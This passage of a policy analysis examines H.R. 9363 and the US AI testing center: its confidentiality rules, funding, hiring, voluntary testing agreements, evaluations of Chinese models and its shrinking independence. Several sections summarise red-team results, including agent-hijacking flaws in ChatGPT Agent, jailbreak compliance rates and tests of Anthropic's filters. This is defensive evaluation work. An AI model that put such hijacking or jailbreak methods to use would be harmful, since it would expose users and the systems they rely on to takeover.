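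The narrow reading still seems better. The discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan contains a nearly identical confidentiality clause and a separate section on state laws. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, that section would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. If the confidentiality clause already prevented states from enforcing such laws, the separate section would be less necessary. The clause's purpose also supports the narrow reading, because developers need assurance that testing won't expose them to new risks, which doesn't require relieving them of existing duties.

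But a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to argue for the broad reading, and courts might take years to resolve the question. Congress could avoid this by restoring the dropped provision and adding that the ban does not apply to information a government obtains from another source.

Even under the narrow reading, states could not use the center as a source of evidence, although it may have better access and better-qualified testers than any state agency. A state that wanted similar evidence for enforcement would have to collect it under its own law.

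### No power to regulate

According to the substitute, the new section "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". These powers overlap, but roughly, regulatory authority lets an official impose requirements on companies, rulemaking authority lets an official write binding rules for them, and enforcement authority lets an official punish them or get a court order against them. The director could not require a test, set a compulsory safety standard, or block a release.

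The House Science Committee's Republican majority described this clause as prohibiting the center from exercising such authority, which is a little stronger than the text. The clause is headed "Prohibition on regulations", but it only establishes that this section of the bill gives the director no such power. A later law could give the center power to regulate without contradicting the clause.

The substitute provides a possible route to such a law. The secretary of commerce may, but need not, study whether to move the center from NIST to another agency in the department or make it its own agency, and may recommend changes to its authority. The 16 June draft mentioned only "additional authority", but the substitute adds "any other change", so the secretary could also recommend reducing the center's authority. Congress would still have to act on any recommendations.

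Another clause would prevent unnecessary duplication of the AI work NIST does under its existing statute, but it doesn't forbid any particular activity. It would matter mainly within NIST, where the laboratories and the center would have to agree on who writes which standards and who runs which tests.

### What changed between the draft and the substitute

The draft is dated two days before Obernolte introduced the bill. Many of the substitute's changes to the draft are "conforming and technical", as the House Science Committee described them. For example, the draft would have had the center assess whether covered frontier systems were adopting standards, and the substitute corrects this to covered entities. But other changes affect what the center would do and for whom.

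| Subject | 16 June draft | 22 June substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Key term | "Covered frontier system" | "Covered artificial intelligence system" |
| Who defines it | The director and the under secretary | The same officials, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the cybersecurity agency |
| Security duty | All AI systems | Covered AI systems only |
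| Voluntary agreements | Any covered entity | Covered entities not located in an adversary country |
| Standards | Support NIST's laboratories and publish the results | Support NIST's laboratories |
| Outside consultation | AI developers, before the center publishes standards | Private bodies, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits, on all the duties |
| Existing duties to report to governments | Expressly unchanged | Not mentioned |

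Dropping "frontier" probably widens the center's testing. The old term suggested the most capable general-purpose models, although the director could have defined it differently. The new term could include an older model or a specialized tool if it affected national or economic security. But the substitute narrowed the duty to evaluate security measures, which had applied to every AI system. Under the draft, that duty might have covered an ordinary customer service chatbot that leaked private data. Under the substitute, the director would have to rely on a more general power to evaluate any relevant system.

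The restriction on agreements would keep a developer in China from asking the center to test its model and perhaps learning from the results how American testers work. The center could still evaluate that developer's models without an agreement. The restriction is based on where an entity is located, regardless of who owns it, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in California might qualify for an agreement unless the director refused to sign.

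Removing the duty to publish standards is a smaller change than it may seem, because NIST's laboratories can publish standards themselves and the center would still help develop them. The change does make it clearer that the center's role is a supporting one. It also removed the special requirement to consult AI developers before publication, but the new consultation clause covers more kinds of private bodies and applies to all of the center's duties.

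The revision left some mistakes in the bill. The table of contents still has the 2025 name, which probably came from the longer draft by Obernolte and Trahan, where the same line appears. The heading of the bill's main section, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", matches the 2024 bill. Neither would have much legal effect, since the operative text clearly gives the new name.

A third apparent mistake is that the operative text assigns several tasks to the "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation". NIST's director holds the title Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, which the 2024 bill used. A court would probably understand who was meant, but the House would do well to correct the title because this official would help appoint the center's director and publish the definition of a covered AI system.

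### A hypothetical test

Suppose the bill has become law and a California developer wants the center to test how well a finished but unreleased model can attack computer networks. Federal policy already encourages such tests. In June, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests, with up to 30 days for testing before release outside the government. H.R. 9363 contains no such period, so the developer's agreement with the center would have to set one.

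1. The developer and the director sign an agreement. They first check that the model fits the definition of a covered AI system. The agreement should also settle who will see the results and whether the center's own findings are confidential, because the bill leaves both points unclear.

2. The developer gives the center access to the model, along with its own test results and a description of the safeguards. The public cannot obtain this material through a Freedom of Information Act request, and the center cannot publish it without the developer's consent.

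3. The center runs the test. It may consult cybersecurity specialists in other federal agencies, and some of the work may be classified. The developer's competitors and the state of California have no right to know that the test is taking place.

4. The result is bad. The model can find and exploit serious weaknesses in software that power companies use, and its safeguards don't reliably prevent this.

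The substitute does not require the center to tell the developer about the problem, though the center presumably would, since otherwise the company could not fix it. If the result were classified, the center might be able to give most of the company's engineers only a general warning.

Federal agencies could learn the details and prepare their own defenses. They could also warn power companies, as long as the warning did not make the developer's information public. The director could send an assessment to the National Security Council and share the information with a similar center in Britain. The secretary could tell Congress in the annual report that AI systems had reached this level of ability. The public might learn nothing, because the clause that lets the director publish evaluations does not mention those done under voluntary agreements.

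The developer could then repair the safeguards, delay the release, limit it to trusted customers, or release the model unchanged, and the director could not stop the release. Federal agencies could not use the developer's information to regulate the developer, but they could probably decline to buy the model, since an ordinary purchasing decision is not regulation.

If the developer released the model unchanged, the center could test the public version under its separate duty to evaluate American systems, without using anything the developer had supplied. The director could then publish the results. A developer who expected this might prefer to fix the problem before release. But by the time of this second test, attackers could already use the model.

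Now suppose criminals use it to shut down a power company. California could investigate using evidence from the attack and from any incident report its own law required, but it could not use the developer's submission to the center. If the incident report repeated facts from that submission, the developer might argue that the state could not use the report either, and a court would have to choose between the narrow and the broad reading of the ban.

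The power company could also sue, because the ban on regulatory use applies only to governments. It could ask the court to order the developer to hand over the developer's own records, but it could not get the center's copy through a public records request.

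## How much money and how many experts would the center get?

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center, twice the most it could receive in fiscal 2026. It would also let the secretary of commerce hire up to 15 technical experts at special rates of pay. The bill's sponsor tried to increase the funding and remove the limit on the number of experts. In April 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027.

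### What the center has now

The $10 million for fiscal 2026 is a maximum, so NIST could give the center less and still follow Congress's directions. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the spending agreement. The statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through the center.

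The center's one other source of money has been the Technology Modernization Fund, which advances money to federal agencies for technology projects. In July 2024 the fund invested $10 million in the center, as much as a full year's appropriation. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said the money would "build the foundation" of the new institute, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund Announces Investments in Nuclear Safety and AI Governance* (2024). By April 2026 NIST had committed about $6.2 million of the investment and repaid 20%, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. The funded project covers evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, and technical research.

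*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, calls the center's staff "tiny" and mentions departures, but gives no headcount.

### Six fiscal years of money, five years of law

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, a total of $120 million. However, the House Science Committee's substitute also has a sunset clause that would end the whole section on the center five years after enactment.

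If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, five months of fiscal 2027 would already have passed, and the section would expire on 1 March 2032, five months into fiscal 2032. The bill would authorize a full $20 million for fiscal 2032, but the center would have a statutory basis for only the first five months of that year. The mismatch is probably deliberate, because any five-year period that starts partway through a fiscal year includes parts of six fiscal years. At a steady rate of $20 million every 12 months, the center would spend $100 million over the five years.

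After the sunset, the Commerce Department could keep running the center under NIST's general AI mission, as it does now. But the center's legal duties and special hiring power would end, and the substitute does not specify what would happen to the pay of experts already hired under that power.

### Obernolte's $100 million

Obernolte's funding amendment would have raised the center's annual funding from $20 million to $100 million, for a six-year total of $600 million. He told the committee that $20 million was "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities, Roll Call reported. The committee then added to those responsibilities but kept the funding at $20 million a year.

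The $100 million figure had been proposed before. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a broader House AI bill would give the center $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029, or $100 million a year. That bill is evidently the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, so Obernolte had already settled on five times the amount in H.R. 9363.

He withdrew the amendment anyway. He conceded it was "not possible right now" to know exactly how much the center needed, and expected to have a better idea once the bill was ready for the House floor.

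In his opening statement, Babin, the chairman, had already said that he fully supported the amendments to raise the center's funding and that the right amount might be even higher. But he wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", and he promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. He didn't say what might undermine that progress. Presumably he feared that a fivefold increase would lose the bill votes outside the committee, among members who care more about federal spending than about AI. The committee can pass a bill with a low figure unanimously, and the House can raise the figure later, although nothing obliges it to.

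### Lofgren's one-year alternative

Lofgren's amendment would have deleted the six years of funding and authorized $38 million for fiscal 2027 alone. Of that, $10 million would have gone to repay any loan to the Commerce Department that existed on the day before the bill became law.

The amendment doesn't identify a loan, but Lofgren probably meant the investment from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was also $10 million. If so, the amendment provided more than NIST needed to repay the rest, because it had already repaid a fifth. Without a separate provision, the repayments would have to come from money NIST could otherwise spend on testing or other research.

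That would have left $28 million for the center's own work, close to the administration's request. The bill would then have named no amount for later years, which is a drawback, but Congress would have had to reconsider the amount within a year instead of committing to a low figure until 2032. Lofgren withdrew this amendment too.

### Fifteen experts and the vice president's salary

Federal agencies normally have to follow civil service rules on recruiting, job classification and pay. The substitute would let the secretary set those rules aside for "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" at the center. The secretary could hire them directly and pay them up to the rate that federal law sets for the vice president. That rate was $289,400 in 2025, when the maximum on the main federal pay scale was $195,200.

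The difference of about $94,000 could matter to a university researcher or an early-career engineer. It would matter less to a senior researcher at a leading AI company, where cash pay alone is often more than the vice president's salary and comes with stock, which a federal agency cannot offer. The center would still have to recruit mostly people who want to do public service or get a few years' experience testing models from many developers.

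Fifteen people at the 2025 ceiling would cost about $4.3 million a year in salary, a little over a fifth of the $20 million. The budget doesn't require the cap, because even at the lower funding level the center could afford more such experts if it spent less on other things.

Obernolte's second amendment would have deleted the cap without replacing it. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, its purpose was to let the center hire enough technical experts to complete its mission. He withdrew it for much the same reason as the first, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. That reason is weaker here, because deleting the cap would let the secretary decide how many experts to hire as the work develops, and the budget would still limit the total.

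The wording of the cap is also ambiguous. The secretary "shall appoint not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", but the subsection contains both the special hiring power and the secretary's general power to appoint officers and employees for the center. Read literally, the cap could mean that the secretary may appoint only 15 people of any kind under the bill. Members evidently did not understand it that way, since they discussed the cap as a limit on experts, and the secretary could probably hire other staff under existing law. Changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would remove the doubt.

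The other problem is that the cap limits how many experts the secretary can appoint, not how many can be employed at one time. If five of the first 15 left for industry, the secretary might have no power to replace them. A separate 2026 proposal for hiring experts, filed with the House Rules Committee, avoids this by capping their number at 25 "at any time".

The secretary's annual report to Congress would have to describe gaps in the center's staff and could recommend remedies, such as fellowships or temporary assignments from other agencies and from outside the government. Borrowing a company's engineers would bring in current expertise cheaply, but they might test the products of their employer or its competitors. The center would need rules to prevent that, which the substitute doesn't contain.

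### What the center might receive for fiscal 2027

The administration has requested an additional $16.053 million for new work at the center, which would bring its total budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the briefing paper for a July hearing with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About $11 million of the increase would expand evaluations of American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The increase would also pay for 34 new AI positions.

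H.R. 9363 would authorize $7 million less for fiscal 2027 than the president requested. Congress could still appropriate more, but opponents of a larger budget could cite the lower figure, which could make the center harder to fund.

The same request would cut NIST's total funding by 53.8%, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. About $663 million of the decrease is the end of one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026. Without those projects, NIST's main research account would fall by 14%, from about $844 million to $729 million. The cuts would affect work close to the center's. The center tests for biological threats, among other risks, and funding for biotechnology measurement and standards would fall by $19 million, to $38 million.

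The House appropriations bill would provide almost the same total for research, $725 million excluding community projects (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). That total does not show how much the center would receive. The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), a much narrower margin than the Science Committee's 29 to 0.

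The Senate was further behind. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but a draft dated 12 November shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its bill for markup. When a fiscal year starts without a new spending law, Congress usually passes a stopgap that keeps agencies near the previous year's funding level, which would give the center about $10 million a year.

These amounts are a very small part of the spending bill that would contain them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular funding. The $27 million request is about one dollar in 3,000 of that, and Obernolte's $100 million would be about one dollar in 800.

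The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, is unlikely to find that H.R. 9363 by itself costs much. In its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), the office reviewed bills the Science Committee had approved in the previous Congress and concluded that they would generally have little or no effect on direct spending. Direct spending is money that can be spent without an annual appropriation, and H.R. 9363 provides no such money.

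### How much would be enough?

Britain's AI Security Institute, the center's closest counterpart, has about eight times the center's annual budget, according to ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million a year. The table compares the American proposals with that figure.

| Proposal | Amount for the center's work, per year | Share of the British budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | About 13% |
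| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | About 25% |
| Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | About 34% |
| Lofgren's amendment, fiscal 2027 only | $28 million, after loan repayment | About 35% |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | About 125% |

The gap between the center and the British institute is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because the center can draw on NIST's other AI work, which has a larger budget than the center's, and on specialists in agencies such as the Department of Energy. But most leading AI companies are American, so the center has at least as much to test as the British institute.

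The budget is harder to compare with the cost of a test. A serious evaluation needs people to design the tasks and check the results, computing power for repeated attempts, and sometimes biologists or people with security clearances. The administration's request allows a rough estimate. Dividing the $16.053 million among the 34 new positions gives about $472,000 each, which would have to cover equipment and computing as well as pay. If a test occupied five such people for three months, it would cost about $590,000. At that rate, $20 million would fund about 34 tests a year, but only if the center did nothing else, and it would also have to develop standards, study foreign systems and write reports. A developer may release several important models in a year, and a test that involved classified information or expensive laboratory work could cost far more.

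OpenAI is among those asking for more. ABC News reported that by August the company had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI stands to benefit, because a developer that submits a model before release wants a quick and competent answer, and an understaffed center may cause delays or miss a problem that later embarrasses the developer. A well-funded voluntary center might also weaken the case for compulsory regulation. OpenAI's support is therefore not neutral evidence of how much money the center needs, but the practical point about staff holds regardless of who makes it.

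The case for restraint is that nobody has shown what $100 million would buy. Obernolte admitted this, and his figure is ten times the current budget. NIST took nearly two years to commit $6.2 million of the modernization money. Although that project was on schedule, the pace raises some doubt about how quickly the center could use a much larger sum. A higher authorization might also change little. Congress authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025 but provided only about $56 million for fiscal 2026.

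These arguments are stronger against $100 million than against a moderate increase. The administration has already explained how it would spend $27 million, so Congress could authorize at least that much without guessing. For later years, it could use the common formula "such sums as may be necessary" and wait for evidence. The secretary could also recommend funding amounts in the optional study of the center's place in the department. If Congress required that study within the first year, members would have the estimate that Obernolte and Babin both said they lacked.

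## What has voluntary testing by the center achieved?

The center has tested dozens of AI models, some before release. Its testers have found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed, and in its reports on Chinese models it has corrected some of the developers' claims. But it publishes little about its tests of American models, and it depends on developers agreeing to take part. H.R. 9363 would write this arrangement into law largely unchanged.

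### Agreements with five developers

The center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set the terms for the center to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The center also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

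On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The table combines the two announcements with what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2025 about the work in between.

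| Date | Developer | Access before or after release | Safeguards on the tested models | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2025, under the 2024 agreement | Anthropic | Both | From none to full | Not stated |
| 2025, under the 2024 agreement | OpenAI | Both | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Both | Often reduced or removed | Allowed |

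Access without safeguards lets testers learn what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Testing only the finished chatbot, which refuses many dangerous requests, shows how well it refuses but not what the model could otherwise do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company also gave government testers design documents and live readings from its safeguards, which an outside researcher with an ordinary account would not have.

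Neither announcement specifies how long a test lasts, which models count as "major", or whether a developer may withhold one from testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The 2026 agreements extended coverage to more developers, but Meta, for example, is not among the five companies named.

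### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The clearest success concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's team used early access to learn how the system was built, later tested the released version, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

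The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

The team found these flaws in a product already in use, so the case supports continuing access more than it supports the pre-release tests that get most of the attention. The attack combined conventional hacking with weaknesses specific to AI, so finding it took specialists in both.

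Anthropic described a longer collaboration. The center and the British institute tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to catch attempts to get around its models' restrictions, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. They found a range of weaknesses, some of them after release. Anthropic patched some and, in one case, restructured its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem. Anthropic did not separate the center's findings from those of the British institute, which has a much larger budget.

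Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025 and chose what to disclose. They had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, so the fixes are probably real. But neither account shows how many of the testers' findings the companies did not act on.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025 and 2026

The AI Action Plan told the center to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

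- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
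- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The security results support this claim better than the cost result, which depended on which American model the center chose for comparison. The hijacking result is a ratio, so the underlying danger could be large or small, and the tests took place in a simulated environment.

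The center's next report on DeepSeek reversed the finding on cost. The center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found only one American model of similar ability and price, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. An office that published only good news about American AI would probably have left this result out.

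The 2026 report also compared the center's results with DeepSeek's own, which showed V4 to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The center put the gap at about eight months.

To combine scores from different benchmarks, the center adapted item response theory, a method developed for human exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

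p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The center estimated the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the record of successes and failures, then converted the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

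Most of that gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks:

- **Abstract reasoning:** 46% for DeepSeek V4 and 79% for GPT-5.5.
- **Rewriting programs in another programming language:** 44% and 78%.
- **Hacking puzzles:** 32% and 71%, with DeepSeek's figure estimated from a subset of the puzzles.

The scores were 90% and 96% on graduate-level science questions, and even closer in mathematics, so different benchmarks would have given a different lag. The center answered part of this objection by committing to its benchmarks before it had the results. It also kept the programming test private so no developer could train a model on the answers.

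### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The center finished its evaluation on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The table gives selected scores, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The margins of uncertainty range from about one to five points.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
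|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | – |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |

The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In cybersecurity, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the center found it well below Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

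The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but its safeguards did not reliably stop it from helping with offensive tasks when the request was not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against it in the hijacking tests, so the weakness the center found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 was evidently not common to all Chinese models.

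Several limits affect these findings:

- The center ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai's online service might give different results.
- The test of malicious cyber requests contained only 30 requests.
- The biology test measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct.
- Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so tests that use only prompts show the minimum risk of misuse.

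The assessment also gives a rare view of what the voluntary agreements provide. For the capability tests, the center used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the public versions' system-level safeguards, which are filters and similar controls around a model. The refusals trained into the models themselves stayed active. Without that access, the center might have mistaken the American models' refusals for a lack of ability and underestimated their lead over the Chinese model.

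The center conducted its latest published evaluation, also from July, jointly with the British institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make available for download by 27 July. According to the UK AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes apparently published the assessment before the download was due, which would have given defenders a few days to prepare for a model that nobody could withdraw once it had been downloaded.

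### Executive Order 14409

The order of June 2026 that asks developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the official text. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, on the basis of classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
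2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, which may be earlier than release to the public. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order also bars using this section to require a license or approval for new models.

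The order puts the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge, and does not name the center. They must consult the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, among other officials. BGR found that the May draft had left the secretary out. Before deciding that a model is covered, the NSA's director must consult other officials, but not the secretary of commerce.

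This was a small role for the office that had announced agreements allowing classified tests only four weeks earlier. One explanation is that the center leads only unclassified evaluations under its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. In practice, the center may do more than the order suggests. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the process was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office.

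H.R. 9363 would leave two overlapping systems, one based on the bill's public definition of a covered AI system and the other on the NSA's classified threshold for a covered frontier model. A model could fall under only one of them. For example, a biology model with no hacking ability could be a covered AI system but would probably not be a covered frontier model, because the order's tests concern only cyber capabilities.

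### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported an official as saying that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the final version to selected companies, which could not scan or photograph it.

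Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed at or about such meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, so no single office, including the center, would be in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

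The framework excludes open models, which is odd because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after a bad result but cannot take back an open model that people have downloaded. An American company about to publish a powerful open-weight model would apparently not be covered, though it could still ask the center for a test under a separate agreement.

A September Axios *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework has no procedure for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that neither the public nor much of the industry knew the thresholds or the trusted partners. A smaller developer could therefore have trouble deciding whether to take part.

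Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests themselves. If the NSA published its cyber benchmark, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn something from the tasks. Publishing the rules on eligibility, confidentiality and the choice of partners doesn't carry the same risk. The choice of partners also has commercial value, since it determines who gets the most capable models first.

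The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Around the beginning of November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

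### What an outsider can verify

Other laboratories could repeat much of the center's work on Chinese models. GLM-5.2 is free to download, several of the benchmarks are public, and the center published its settings, computing budgets and margins of error. The center also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, including the programming test on which the center contradicted Z.ai.

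The record on American models is much harder to check. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including tests of unreleased leading models, but its announcement lists neither the models nor the results. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the center published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, including one described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The detailed ones used American models for comparison. On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news included no model evaluation newer than Kimi K3's, though it did include newer guidance documents.

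The center has reasons to keep some results private. A description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, and a developer might not submit another model if the center embarrasses it. But the center could publish less sensitive facts, such as which models it tested, for how long, for which risks, and whether it tested them before release. That would let Congress tell a thorough test from a brief look. H.R. 9363 would not require the center to publish any of this.

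The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best public evidence so far that the tests change anything. They show that the center can find serious problems that a capable developer has missed, but not how often it does so or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

### When a developer declines

If a developer refuses to take part, the center can only test the public version after its release, as it does with Chinese models. It then has neither the unprotected versions nor the developer's documents. The center's evaluation of GLM-5.2 ended 22 days after the model's release.

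A developer that has long cooperated with a tester may still withhold its next model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the British institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The institute could examine the model later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before release. Only selected American organizations had access to Mythos 5.1 at first, so the case does not show that Anthropic would refuse the center.

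The federal government has stronger powers than the center. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives a slightly different account, in which the government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens in June 2026 and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. Either way, the restriction did not come from the center's voluntary agreements.

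Such powers probably make developers more willing to cooperate, since a company that refuses a test might expect worse treatment later. The center's good access may therefore depend partly on pressure from elsewhere in the government, and the center might get fewer models to test if an administration applied less pressure. The Congressional Research Service warns that gaps could arise if major developers decline, and suggests that Congress consider whether to require some tests before release. The public might not learn that a developer had declined, because the center does not announce which models it has asked for.

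## Would a law protect the center's independence?

H.R. 9363 would protect the center's existence much better than its independence. In 2026 the center lost two directors, stopped publishing reports on particular AI models, and came under closer White House control. The bill would not have prevented any of this. The table lists the main events and the most the bill would have done about each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely effect of the bill |
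|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Director Collin Burns loses his post after four days | None |
| May | The Commerce Department deletes a web page on testing agreements | None |
| June | White House officials tell the center to pause public reports on AI models | Might have slowed it |
| 20 July | Director Chris Fall resigns, and NIST's head becomes acting director | Might have exposed the long vacancy |
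| After 29 September | The center becomes CAISSI | Would have prevented a change of legal name |
| October and November | News outlets report that the center's officials will answer to the White House | Might have exposed it |

### Two directors gone in three months

Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

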